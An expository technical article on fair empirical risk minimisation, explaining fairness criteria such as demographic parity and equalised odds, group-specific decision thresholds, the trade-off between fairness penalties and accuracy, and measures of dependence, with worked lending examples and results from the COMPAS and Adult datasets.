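# Fair empirical risk minimisation by regularisation: penalising dependence on a sensitive attribute and paying for it in accuracy

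## Fair empirical risk minimisation and its objective

Fair empirical risk minimisation trains a predictive model so that its decisions depend less on a person's sex, race, age or other protected characteristic. Ordinary training picks the model with the smallest average error on past cases. The fair version adds a penalty that grows with the statistical dependence between the decisions and the characteristic, and picks the model with the smallest sum of error and penalty. Most of the research concerns yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or release a defendant. A model can be accurate overall on such decisions and still decide against members of one group far more often than another.

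### Learning from past cases

Supervised learning starts from cases with a known outcome. For example, a bank holds records of past borrowers, each with features X (income, debts, years in the current job) and a label Y, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. The bank wants a rule that turns a new applicant's features into a prediction Ŷ. Its analysts choose a family of candidate rules and a loss function, which measures the error in each prediction. The family might be all logistic regressions, which convert a weighted sum of the features into a probability between 0 and 1. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, but training usually uses a smoother loss such as cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives less probability to the actual outcome.

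The bank wants to minimise the risk, which is the expected loss over everyone who might apply. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows the distribution that future applicants come from. Empirical risk minimisation replaces it with the average loss over the N records in hand and picks the rule with the lowest average. In *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020) explain that, for well-chosen families of rules, the chosen rule will do almost as well on new cases as the best rule in the family, so long as the new cases come from the same distribution as the old. They also point out that the model learns whatever bias the old records contain.

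A low average also does not show who bears the errors. The best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial score, widely used in the United States, for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica found in 2016 that it was about equally accurate for black and white defendants. But among people who did not reoffend, the share labelled high-risk was almost twice as large for black defendants as for white ones, as Bechavod and Ligett (2017) recount in *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification*. The records behind that finding, from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014, are now a standard test set. The task is to predict whether a person reoffends within two years, with race as the sensitive attribute. Papers filter the records differently. Bechavod and Ligett's version has 5,278 people, while Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*,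 keep 3,373 and predict only violent offences.

### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

The sensitive attribute, written S, is the group membership on which decisions should not depend. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call removing S from the data ineffective because of "redundant encodings", other features from which S can be inferred. The standard example is the home address, which Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012) use in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*. If people of one race mostly live in one district, a credit model that uses addresses can mark them down even without a race column. This is called redlining, after the practice of drawing red lines on maps round minority neighbourhoods. Features that stand in for S are called proxies, and Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches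 to Algorithmic Fairness*, still gives them as the reason that removing S fails.

Kamishima and colleagues illustrate the problem with two equations, Y = X + noise and S = X + independent noise. Given X, S adds no information about Y, so a model loses no accuracy by leaving S out. Its predictions are still correlated with S, because both depend on X. Deleting the S column therefore makes the predictions independent of S given the remaining features, but not unconditionally independent of S.

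The Adult dataset, the other standard test set, shows how little deleting the sensitive attribute can achieve. The task is to predict from 1994 US census data whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The main file has 32,561 records, about a third of them women, and a second file has another 16,281. Kamishima and colleagues used the second file, in which about 30% of the men and 11% of the women have high incomes, a difference of 0.19. A program that predicted a low income for everybody would be right about three times in four. When their logistic regression had access to sex, the rate at which it predicted high incomes was 0.189 higher for men than for women. Without access to sex, the difference was 0.184. For naive Bayes, a cruder classifier that treats the features as independent of one another within each class, removing sex reduced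 the difference from 0.332 to 0.267, which was still larger than the difference in the records. Kamishima and colleagues attribute this to the tendency of learning algorithms to drop rare patterns, and women with high incomes are the rarest combination in the file.

### Three criteria of independence

Take a lender that decides on 100 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Accepted | Refused | Total |
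|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Group B | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Both | 80 | 120 | 200 |

*Demographic parity* requires the decision to be statistically independent of S. For a yes-or-no decision that means equal acceptance rates:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid S=A)=P(\hat Y=1\mid S=B)$$

Here the rates are 0.50 and 0.30. Their difference, the parity gap, is 0.20, and their ratio is 0.6. With 80 acceptances in total, parity would mean 40 in each group. The dependence is also visible in a single cell of the table. Accepted members of group A make up 50/200 = 0.25 of all applicants, whereas under independence their share would be the overall acceptance rate times the share of group A, 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20.

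*Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses both the gap and the ratio, under the names mean difference and mean ratio. The two measures can differ on which model is worse. Acceptance rates of 0.05 and 0.01 give a gap of 0.04 and a ratio of 0.2, while rates of 0.95 and 0.75 give the lender's gap of 0.20 and a ratio of 0.79. The ratio has the longer official history. Del Barrio and colleagues trace the "four-fifths rule", which sets the threshold at 0.8, to a Californian employment regulator in 1971.

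Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others, consider demographic parity seriously flawed. A lender can satisfy it by accepting good risks from group A and bad risks from group B, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. This may happen unintentionally when the lender has little data on group B. If the groups repay at different rates, parity also rules out a perfectly accurate predictor.

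Their own criterion, *equalised odds*, requires Ŷ to be independent of S among people with the same true outcome. For the lender, this means equal true positive rates (the share accepted among those who would repay) and equal false positive rates (the share accepted among those who would default). *Equal opportunity* is a weaker version that applies only to people whose true outcome is favourable, and its usual measure is the gap in true positive rates. When the label 1 means something bad, such as reoffending in COMPAS, the favourable outcome is 0 and the relevant gap is in false positive rates.

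We cannot tell from the acceptance table whether the lender meets either of these. Suppose 50 people in group A and 30 in group B would repay, and the lender accepts exactly those people. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0, so equalised odds holds even though the parity gap is 0.20. Now suppose 60 people in each group would repay. The lender accepts 45 of them in A and 27 in B, along with 5 of the 40 who would default in A and 3 of the 40 in B. The acceptance table is the same, but the true positive rates are now 0.75 in A and 0.45 in B, a gap of 0.30, and the false positive rates are 0.125 and 0.075.

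Nor can a builder ask for everything at once. A group's acceptance rate is its repayment rate times its true positive rate, plus its default rate times its false positive rate. If equalised odds holds, both groups share one true positive rate (TPR) and one false positive rate (FPR), and del Barrio and colleagues subtract one group's acceptance rate from the other's to get

$$\text{parity gap}=\big[P(Y=1\mid S=A)-P(Y=1\mid S=B)\big]\times(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$$

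For the flawless lender this is (0.50 − 0.30) × (1 − 0) = 0.20. The product is zero only if the groups repay at the same rate or if the model is useless because it accepts future defaulters and future repayers at the same rate. So whenever repayment rates differ, a useful model must violate at least one of the two criteria.

The choice between equalised odds and demographic parity depends largely on how far one trusts the labels. Equalised odds treats the labels Y as correct. Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* that if lenders have charged a minority higher interest because they thought it risky, the higher payments may have caused some of the defaults, and a correction that relies on those labels could make matters less fair than no correction. Demographic parity does not use the labels, so it avoids this error,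 but both of Hardt and colleagues' objections apply to it.

### Writing the objective

Once the builder has chosen a criterion, the training problem fits on one line. In Lowy and colleagues' form, with slightly simpler notation, it is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)\;+\;\lambda\,\hat D\big(\hat Y_\theta,\,S\big)$$

θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, such as the weights in a logistic regression. The sum, divided by N, is the average loss from ordinary empirical risk minimisation, where ℓ is the loss on record i, which has features xᵢ and label yᵢ. D̂ is the dependence penalty, a number that is zero when the model's outputs Ŷ are independent of S in the training records and positive otherwise. Mutual information, several kinds of correlation and the plain parity gap can all serve as D̂. The penalty weight λ is zero or more and sets how much the penalty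 counts relative to the average loss, with λ = 0 giving ordinary training. If D̂ is the parity gap and λ is 0.5, the penalty adds 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 to the objective for the lender's model. A model with no gap would have a lower objective as long as its average loss was less than 0.10 higher.

The hat on D marks an estimate from the training records. The builder wants to minimise the population version of the objective, which replaces the two estimates with the expected loss and the true dependence.

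A small change in θ usually changes nobody's decision, so the gap stays the same until one applicant flips from refusal to acceptance and it jumps. Training methods that follow slopes can't reduce such a gap, because its slope is zero almost everywhere. Lowy and colleagues therefore use a surrogate, a smooth quantity that stands in for the yes-or-no one. They count probabilities, so an applicant with a predicted probability of 0.7 adds 0.7 of an acceptance to the group's total, and the penalty varies smoothly with θ. If the lender later accepts everyone above 0.5 and refuses the rest, the real gap can differ from the smoothed one.

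Engineers already add penalties to the loss to stop a model from fitting the noise in its training data, a practice called regularisation. Bechavod and Ligett took inspiration from it, but note that a fairness penalty depends on the data as well as the model, whereas the ordinary penalty depends only on the model, typically on the size of its weights. A fairness penalty also has to be computed over groups of people, since a single record has no parity gap. Many systems use both penalties, and papers differ in the symbols they use for the weights. Berk and colleagues write λ for the fairness weight, while Kamishima and colleagues write η for it and λ for the ordinary weight.

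So far the penalty has aimed at demographic parity. To aim at equalised odds, one splits the training records by their true label, computes the same measure of dependence inside each part, and averages the results in proportion to the size of the parts:

$$\hat D(\hat Y_\theta,S\mid Y)=\sum_{y}\hat P(Y=y)\;\hat D(\hat Y_\theta,S\mid Y=y)$$

No term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if the prediction is independent of S within every label, which is the definition of equalised odds. Keeping only the term for the favourable label gives equal opportunity. With the gap as the measure, the flawless lender's penalty is 0.20 under demographic parity and zero under equalised odds. For the lender with 60 good payers in each group, the penalty is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20 under equalised odds and 0.30 under equal opportunity. The gaps must be absolute values so that they cannot cancel. *Trade-offs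 Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) writes equalised odds as an average of signed differences, under which a group's lead of 0.1 in one rate would cancel its lag of 0.1 in the other.

Computing the penalty requires S for the training records, but the finished model need not receive S. Song and colleagues call a model *attribute-aware* if it has S both in training and when making decisions, and *attribute-blind* if it has S only in training. Kamishima and colleagues' model is attribute-aware, with a separate set of weights for each value of S. Berk and colleagues try both arrangements. Their "single model" predicts from the other features alone, with S entering only through the penalty, while their "separate models" fit one rule per group. Attribute-blind training differs from simply deleting S because the penalty favours putting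 less weight on the proxies for S.

### Between changing the data and changing the decisions

Researchers classify methods for making models fairer by the stage at which they act. Some methods change the data before training: they reweight or resample the records, or transform the features until little trace of S remains. Any model can then use the result, but the transformation is not tailored to how that model will learn. Other methods leave the model alone and adjust its decisions afterwards, for instance with a different acceptance threshold for each group. They work on any model, even one whose internals are hidden, though group thresholds require S when each decision is made. The dependence penalty belongs to a third class, which acts during training. It lets the optimiser trade accuracy against dependence directly, but requires access to the training process and often heavier computation.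 This third class is the largest. Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Max Hort and others that counted 212 publications in it, compared with 123 on changing the data and 56 on adjusting decisions.

The penalty dates from 2011, when Kamishima, Akaho and Jun Sakuma presented it at a workshop on privacy in data mining. They added an estimate of the mutual information between the prediction and the sensitive attribute to the objective of logistic regression. The workshop version computed this estimate from each group's average features, which was a poor approximation. In the 2012 paper, Kamishima and colleagues instead averaged the model's predictions over the members of each group, and they named the result the prejudice remover. On the Adult data, a fairness weight of 15 cut the parity gap from 0.189 to 0.050 and accuracy from 85.1% to 80.1%. They also reported that the objective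 is not convex and that training sometimes got stuck in a local minimum, a point that is better than everything near it but not the best overall.

Two papers from the summer of 2017 avoided that difficulty with convex penalties, for which every local minimum is also a global minimum. Berk and colleagues pair each person in one group with each person in the other, take the difference between the two predictions, and give more weight to pairs with similar true outcomes. Their individual penalty squares each difference before combining them, while their group penalty combines them first, so differences in opposite directions can cancel. Bechavod and Ligett targeted the error rates that had caused the COMPAS controversy. Among people with the same true label, they penalise the difference between the two groups' average distances from the model's decision boundary. This is a fairly loose surrogate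 for the difference in error rates, because two groups can have the same average distance but different shares of people on the wrong side of the boundary.

Bechavod and Ligett also argued for intervening during training rather than afterwards, using an example adapted from Blake Woodworth and others. Half of all people have the label 1. Group membership matches the label 90% of the time, and one other feature matches it 80% of the time. The most accurate classifier uses group membership alone and errs in 10% of cases, but it is as unfair as a classifier can be, because it accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Its decisions don't depend on the other feature, so adjusting them afterwards to equalise the odds can do no better than a coin toss, which errs in 50% of cases. When Bechavod and Ligett trained a linear classifier on 5,000 such cases and raised the penalty weight far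 enough, it switched to using the other feature, which satisfies equalised odds exactly and errs in 20% of cases.

The example depends on starting from yes-or-no decisions. A probability score for the same people would have kept the information in the second feature, and Hardt and colleagues prove that adjusting the best possible score yields the best possible classifier under equalised odds. The case for a penalty in training is therefore strongest when the score is much worse than the best possible one, which can happen when the family of candidate models is narrow.

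## How the penalty weight changes the best decision rule

Suppose the lender knows the best possible score for every applicant, which is the true probability of repayment given the features, η(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x). No real lender knows this, but the assumption separates the loss of accuracy due to the fairness criterion itself from the further loss due to a weak model or a poor training method. It also gives a builder a target for training.

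Menon and Williamson worked out the best penalised rule for every value of λ in *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017). They published the result in *The cost of fairness in binary classification* (2018), and Song and colleagues restate it as the starting point for their own conditions on surrogates.

### A threshold for each group

Without a penalty, accepting an applicant is a mistake with probability 1 − η and refusing is a mistake with probability η, so the lender should accept whenever η is above ½.

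Now add λ times the parity gap, taken as group A's acceptance rate minus group B's, where A is the group that the lender accepts more often. Let π_A and π_B be the groups' shares of all N applicants. One more mistake raises the error rate by 1/N, while one more acceptance in A raises A's acceptance rate by 1/(Nπ_A). Counted in mistakes, each acceptance in A therefore costs an extra λ/π_A, and each acceptance in B saves λ/π_B. An attribute-aware lender should accept a member of A only if (1 − η) + λ/π_A is less than η, and a member of B only if (1 − η) − λ/π_B is less than η. Rearranging gives

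$$\text{A: accept if }\;\eta>\tfrac12+\frac{\lambda}{2\pi_A}\qquad\qquad\text{B: accept if }\;\eta>\tfrac12-\frac{\lambda}{2\pi_B}$$

The objective is a sum over applicants, and no one's term depends on how the lender treats anyone else, so we can find the best decision for each applicant separately. The penalty only raises one group's cut-off and lowers the other's, without changing the ranking within either group.

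The smaller group's threshold moves further, since each decision in a small group changes that group's rate more. If A makes up 90% of applicants, a λ of 0.05 raises A's threshold to 0.53 and lowers B's to 0.25. Menon and Williamson scale λ differently, so their formulas look slightly different. They also allow the two kinds of mistake to be weighted differently, in which case a number c replaces ½.

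Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derive group thresholds differently, using the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The lemma describes the test that detects the most true effects for a fixed rate of false alarms. They replace detections with accuracy and false alarms with the gap, which gives the most accurate rule for any permitted gap.

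A builder can also get shifted thresholds from ordinary training by changing the loss assigned to each kind of mistake. If accepting a defaulter has a loss of t and refusing a good payer has a loss of 1 − t, the rule with the lowest expected loss accepts every applicant with η above t and refuses the rest. For a threshold of 0.6, the losses are 0.6 and 0.4. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends this to losses that vary by applicant and proves that minimising the expected loss gives the best fair rule.

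### An example with uniform scores

In this example, groups A and B are the same size. Repayment probabilities are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in A and from 0 to 0.8 in B, so on average 60% of A and 40% of B repay.

With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the lender accepts 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% of A and 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of B, a gap of 25 percentage points. Its accuracy is 71.25% in both groups. Even a lender that knows η perfectly can't do better, because most of these applicants are far from certain to repay or default.

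The groups are equal in size, so π_A = π_B = ½ and the formulas above give thresholds of ½ + λ and ½ − λ. At λ = 0.1 these are 0.6 and 0.4. The lender now accepts half of each group, and its accuracy is 70%, which is 1.25 percentage points lower than without the penalty.

To find the cost of going only part of the way, call the shift in each threshold s. The gap is then 0.25 − 2.5s. An applicant in A with η = 0.51 is almost a coin toss, and refusing that person adds only 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 expected mistakes. Refusing someone with η = 0.59 adds 0.18. Adding up these amounts from 0.5 to 0.5 + s gives s², and dividing by the width of the score range gives a loss of s²/0.8 in group A. Group B loses the same amount through extra acceptances. Substituting s = 0.4 × (0.25 − gap),

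$$\text{accuracy lost}=0.2\,(0.25-\text{gap})^2$$

Halving the gap to 12.5 points lowers accuracy by 0.31 percentage points, a quarter of the loss from closing it entirely. The decisions the lender was least sure about change first, and narrowing the gap further changes decisions it was surer about.

### When the model does not see the attribute

A lender that may not lawfully use separate thresholds, or that does not hold S when it decides, needs a rule that depends on x alone. The best it can do is guess. Let q(x) = P(S = A | X = x) be the probability that an applicant with features x belongs to group A. Accepting this applicant costs an extra λ/π_A with probability q and saves λ/π_B with probability 1 − q. The average of the two, after some algebra, gives the attribute-blind rule:

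$$\text{accept if}\quad \eta(x)>\tfrac12+\frac{\lambda\,\big(q(x)-\pi_A\big)}{2\,\pi_A\pi_B}$$

If an applicant's features carry no information about group, q = π_A and the threshold is the usual ½. The threshold rises as the features point more strongly to A and falls as they point more strongly to B. If the features reveal the group completely, q is 1 or 0 and the thresholds are the same two as in the attribute-aware rule.

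The uniform scores show how badly the penalty can work when the features are poor guides to the group. Suppose the lender sees only the repayment probability. Everyone above 0.8 is in A, everyone below 0.2 is in B, and people in between are equally likely to be in either. In that middle range q is ½, so the penalty has no effect. Above 0.8 the threshold is ½ + λ, so no decisions change until λ reaches 0.3.

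After that the gap narrows, and it reaches zero at λ = 0.4. By then the lender refuses people with repayment probabilities between 0.8 and 0.9, because they must belong to A, and accepts people between 0.1 and 0.2, because they must belong to B. It still refuses everyone between 0.2 and 0.5. Accuracy is 62.5%, so parity lowers accuracy by 8.75 points, seven times as much as with separate thresholds. No lender would want this rule, but it is the most accurate one that achieves parity using only that feature.

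An attribute-blind model can therefore approach the attribute-aware optimum only to the extent that its features predict group membership. The penalty on such a model has to act through the same proxies that made deleting S ineffective.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, extend the attribute-blind rule to more than two outcomes and more than two groups. The rule scores each possible outcome and chooses the one with the highest score. An outcome's score is its probability plus a correction for every group. To calculate each correction, the rule divides the applicant's estimated probability of belonging to the group by the group's share of the population. The correction is one minus this ratio, times a multiplier specific to that outcome and group.

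Menon and Williamson turned the formula into a practical method. They fit one logistic regression for the outcome and another for group membership, then combine the two probability estimates as the rule prescribes. The method's performance depends on the quality of both estimates, but changing λ requires no retraining. On a German credit dataset, with age over 25 as the sensitive attribute, the method did about as well as an established one that trains under a fairness constraint, and better at the strictest fairness levels. On artificial data it did slightly worse at those levels, apparently because plain logistic regression could not represent the curved boundary between the classes. Adding squared features put it slightly ahead.

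### Equal opportunity

Under equal opportunity the penalty applies to the gap in true positive rates. Accepting an applicant affects that gap only if the applicant would in fact repay, which happens with probability η. The extra cost is therefore proportional to η, and the correction multiplies the score instead of shifting the threshold by a fixed amount:

$$\text{A: }\;\eta\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{2P(Y=1,S=A)}\right)>\tfrac12\qquad\text{B: }\;\eta\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{2P(Y=1,S=B)}\right)>\tfrac12$$

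The attribute-blind version again replaces membership with the probability that an applicant belongs to A, but this time conditioned on repayment as well as the features.

In the uniform example, a common threshold of 0.5 accepts 78% of the good payers in A and 61% of those in B. A λ of about 0.066 moves the thresholds to roughly 0.56 for A and 0.43 for B, which brings both rates to 71%. Accuracy falls to 70.7%, so the loss under equal opportunity is less than half the loss under parity. The lender still accepts 55% of applicants in A and 46% in B.

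### Absolute, squared and signed penalties

The derivation so far used a signed gap, A's rate minus B's. That works as long as A is ahead. A builder who wants neither group to lead has to penalise the size of the gap, and can use either its absolute value or its square. With the cost formula from the uniform example we can compare all three exactly. The best rule under each penalty minimises 0.2 × (0.25 − gap)² plus the penalty, which leads to these gaps:

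| λ | Absolute: λ\|gap\| | Squared: λ gap² | Signed: λ gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.07 | −1 |

With the absolute penalty, the best rule achieves exact parity once λ reaches 0.1. This is because, near parity, each unit of gap removed lowers accuracy by 0.1, while it lowers the penalty by λ all the way down to a gap of zero. Increasing λ further doesn't change the rule, because going past zero would make the penalty grow again.

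The squared penalty gives a gap of 0.25/(1 + 5λ), which shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. The penalty's slope is 2λ times the gap, so it falls as the gap closes, while the accuracy lost per unit of gap closed does not. At λ = 10, a gap of half a percentage point remains. The squared penalty has the advantage of being smooth. Bechavod and Ligett proposed both versions of their penalty and introduced the squared one because the absolute value has a kink at zero, where its slope is undefined.

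With the signed penalty, increasing λ keeps moving the thresholds even after the groups reach parity. At λ = 0.2, the thresholds are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, which reverses the original gap and lowers accuracy to 66.25%. At λ = 0.5, the lender refuses everyone in A and accepts everyone in B, and accuracy falls to 40%.

Song and colleagues saw an overshoot of this kind on real data. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier fitted to leave a wide margin between the two classes, on 150,000 consumer credit records, with a penalty linear in the model's score. The task was to predict serious delinquency, the sensitive attribute was being under 25, and the criterion was equal opportunity. The gap in true positive rates was 0.127 without the penalty, close to zero near λ = 1, and 0.489 at λ = 2. The accuracy loss could offset the penalty only up to a fixed strength, and beyond that the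 scores of the younger group kept rising.

A penalty linear in the score can also leave no best model. Scores, unlike acceptance rates, have no upper limit, so if λ is too large, the objective can fall without bound as the scores grow. This happened above λ = 1.18 in one of Song and colleagues' logistic regression simulations.

Menon and Williamson use the signed form but allow λ to be negative, because a limit on the size of the gap is two limits, one on A's lead and one on B's. The weight λ is the difference between the two limits' multipliers. The absolute penalty sets the sign automatically and gives the same thresholds as a signed penalty whose weight is capped at the value that gives parity, here 0.1.

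### When a penalty and a constraint give the same models

The builder could instead choose the most accurate model whose gap is at most ε. In the uniform example, limiting the gap and penalising it give the same set of rules. A limit of 0.125 gives the same thresholds as an absolute penalty with λ = 0.05.

Every model that minimises error plus λ|gap| is also the most accurate model among those whose gap is no larger than its own, because a more accurate one would have a lower objective. The converse, that every limit on the gap has a matching λ, holds only if the curve of error against gap is convex, meaning that it never rises above the straight line between any two of its points.

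For the ideal lender, the curve of lowest error against gap is convex. Menon and Williamson prove this by taking the best rules for two different gaps and tossing a coin for each applicant to choose between them. The error of this mixture is the average of the two errors, and its gap is at most the average of the two gaps. The best rule at the average gap does at least as well as the mixture, so the curve lies on or below the straight line joining the two points. A line touching the curve from below at a chosen limit on the gap then has slope −λ, where λ is the penalty weight corresponding to that limit. Zeng and colleagues also prove convexity, and note that closing the gap further adds more error as the gap gets smaller. Zhang and colleagues find that penalty and constraint also reach the same optimum with many outcomes and groups, provided that the model may decide partly by chance. Menon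 and Williamson caution that their proof covers the difference in acceptance rates but not the ratio.

Many applicants can have exactly the same score, for example when there are only a few yes-or-no features. Moving the threshold past that score changes the decision for all of them at once, so the gap between groups may skip past the permitted value. Zeng and colleagues show that the best rule in that case has to accept a carefully chosen fraction of these applicants at random.

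Even when the curve is convex, the penalty can fail to determine a single gap if part of the curve is straight. The flawless lender, with 50 good payers in A and 30 in B, is an example. Each changed decision adds one mistake in 200, or 0.005, and reduces the gap by 0.01. With an absolute penalty and λ below 0.5, any change raises the objective, so the gap stays at 0.20. Above 0.5, each change lowers the objective until the lender reaches parity. At exactly 0.5, every gap between 0 and 0.20 gives the same objective. A lender who wants a gap of 0.10 can set it as a constraint but can't reliably get it from a penalty of this form.

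The trouble is worse when the curve is not convex. Imagine that training can produce only three models:

| Model | Error | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Q | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| R | 0.30 | 0 |

A limit of 0.10 on the gap selects Q. But P minimises error + λ|gap| when λ is below 0.5, and R minimises it when λ is above 0.5, so no weight selects Q. Choosing between P and R by coin toss would give an error of 0.25 at the same gap, which beats Q, but a bank may not want to decide loans at random. A squared penalty selects Q for any λ between 2 and 4, because squaring the gaps changes the shape of the trade-off curve.

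Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a continuous example in which no penalty weight c produces the constrained solution. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where sin x equals ε. The penalised objective, cos x + c sin x, is concave, so its minimum is always at an end of the range. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is lower than it needs to be and cos x is at its largest.

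Ramirez and colleagues also prove that the penalty and the constraint give the same solution in convex problems when the right weight is known. Training a neural network is rarely a convex problem, and a builder can't easily check whether the trade-off curve is non-convex near the desired gap, because that requires solving the constrained problem first. A non-convex curve is one possible reason for the gap to jump from large to small as λ increases.

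### The least that parity can cost

The formula for the accuracy loss with uniform scores applies only to that example. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a lower bound on error that holds for any data and training method. If a classifier satisfies demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates (the share of each group whose true label is 1).

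The proof is short. Let b_A and b_B be the base rates, e_A and e_B the error rates, and r the acceptance rate that both groups share under parity. In group A, the base rate minus the acceptance rate equals the share of people wrongly refused minus the share wrongly accepted. That difference can't be larger in size than the sum of the two shares, which is e_A. The same holds in B, and so

$$|b_A-b_B|\;\le\;|b_A-r|+|r-b_B|\;\le\;e_A+e_B$$

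If some gap remains, the two acceptance rates differ by that amount, and the bound falls to |b_A − b_B| minus the gap.

The flawless lender meets the bound exactly. To reach parity at 40 acceptances per group, it refuses 10 good payers in A and accepts 10 defaulters in B. The error rate is 0.10 in each group, and the two rates sum to 0.20, the difference in base rates. Zhao and Gordon's example is the extreme case in which everyone in one group has label 1 and everyone in the other has label 0. Accepting everybody satisfies parity, with an error rate of 0 in the first group and 1 in the second.

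At least one group must therefore have an error rate of half the difference or more. Overall accuracy can still be high if that group is small. Suppose group B made up 5% of the flawless lender's applicants. The lender could keep its perfect record in A and accept 20 extra defaulters per 100 applicants in B. Its error rate would then be 20% in B but 1% overall.

However, the bound applies to total error rather than the additional error due to parity. In the uniform example, the base rates differ by 0.20, while the two error rates add up to 0.575 before the penalty and 0.60 after it, so the bound holds but gives no information about the increase of 0.025. It is similarly loose on the Adult data. In Zhao and Gordon's version, the base rates of men and women differ by 0.197, but the error rates of their ordinary neural network, trained with no fairness term, already add up to 0.275. The bound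 is informative mainly when the labels can be predicted with little error.

Parity sometimes requires no loss of accuracy even when base rates differ. Suppose half of group A repays with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.4, while in group B the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1. The base rates are 0.65 and 0.35. The most accurate rule, a threshold of 0.5, accepts the half of each group that is more likely to repay, so it already satisfies parity.

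Menon and Williamson state that, in general, a limit on the gap does not increase the risk as long as the best unpenalised rule already satisfies it. This is likely if the features carry little information about the group, or if the applicants who look like members of A are no more likely than others to have scores above the threshold. Once the limit does change decisions, the risk increases by the distance between η and the ordinary threshold, summed over everyone whose decision changes (and doubled if we count plain errors). Correcting a large difference in base rates therefore adds little risk if many people are close to the threshold, but correcting even a small one adds a lot if almost nobody is.

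The bound does not apply to other criteria. The flawless lender, for example, satisfies equal opportunity with no loss of accuracy. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) makes the same point about accuracy parity, which requires only that the two groups have equal error rates.

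## Choosing a measure of dependence

Shifting each group's decision threshold is optimal when the penalty is on the parity gap itself. Gradient-based training methods can't use that penalty directly, so they need another measure of dependence. With two groups and binary decisions, the usual measures are nearly equivalent. The choice matters more when the penalty applies to scores, the sensitive attribute has many values, or there are several sensitive attributes.

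### Five measures on one table

In the lender's acceptance table, accepted and refused members of group A make up 0.25 and 0.25 of all applicants, and those of group B make up 0.15 and 0.35. Call these four shares p. Under independence the shares, q, would be 0.20, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.30. With S = 1 for group A and S = 0 for group B, the common measures take these values:

| Measure | Formula | Value |
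|---|---|---|
| Covariance | E[ŶS] − E[Ŷ]E[S] | 0.05 |
| Correlation | covariance ÷ (0.490 × 0.5), the two standard deviations | 0.204 |
| Chi-squared divergence | Σ (p − q)²/q | 0.0417 |
| Mutual information | Σ p ln(p/q) | 0.021 nats |
| Total variation | ½ Σ \|p − q\| | 0.10 |

A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The last three measures belong to one family, the f-divergences:

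$$D_f=\sum q\,f\!\left(\frac{p}{q}\right),\qquad f\text{ convex},\; f(1)=0$$

Setting f(t) to (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, which Lowy and colleagues use and call ERMI. Setting it to t ln t gives mutual information, and setting it to |t − 1|/2 gives total variation. The training method f-FERM works with any f-divergence.

All five measures are zero exactly when the parity gap is zero. If r is the overall acceptance rate, then

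$$\text{covariance}=\pi_A\pi_B\times\text{gap},\qquad \chi^2=\frac{\pi_A\pi_B\times\text{gap}^2}{r(1-r)}$$

Total variation is twice the absolute value of the covariance, so it behaves like the absolute penalty. Mutual information is about half the chi-squared divergence when the dependence is weak, and both behave like the squared penalty, which shrinks the gap but never fully closes it.

If group B made up only 5% of applicants, the same gap of 0.20 would give a covariance of 0.0095, and λ would have to be about five times larger to have the same effect. The chi-squared divergence divides by r(1 − r), so it weighs a gap of 0.04 almost nine times as heavily when the lender accepts 3% of applicants as when it accepts half. That suits a builder who cares about ratios, but it also lets training lower the penalty without changing the gap, by moving the overall acceptance rate towards one half.

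With an attribute like age, some measures of dependence can be zero while others are at their maximum. Suppose applicants' ages are spread evenly from 20 to 70, and the lender accepts exactly those between 35 and 55. The average age is 45 among both accepted applicants and all applicants, so covariance and correlation are zero, although age alone determines every decision. Mutual information is 0.67 nats, the highest value possible when 40% of applicants are accepted. Rényi correlation, the largest correlation between any function of one variable and any function of the other, is 1.

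### Covariance and mutual information on scores

The covariance penalty comes from work by Muhammad Bilal Zafar and others in 2017. It replaces each decision with the model's score f(x), where a positive score means acceptance:

$$\hat D=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (s_i-\pi_A)\,f(x_i)=\pi_A\pi_B\,(\bar f_A-\bar f_B)$$

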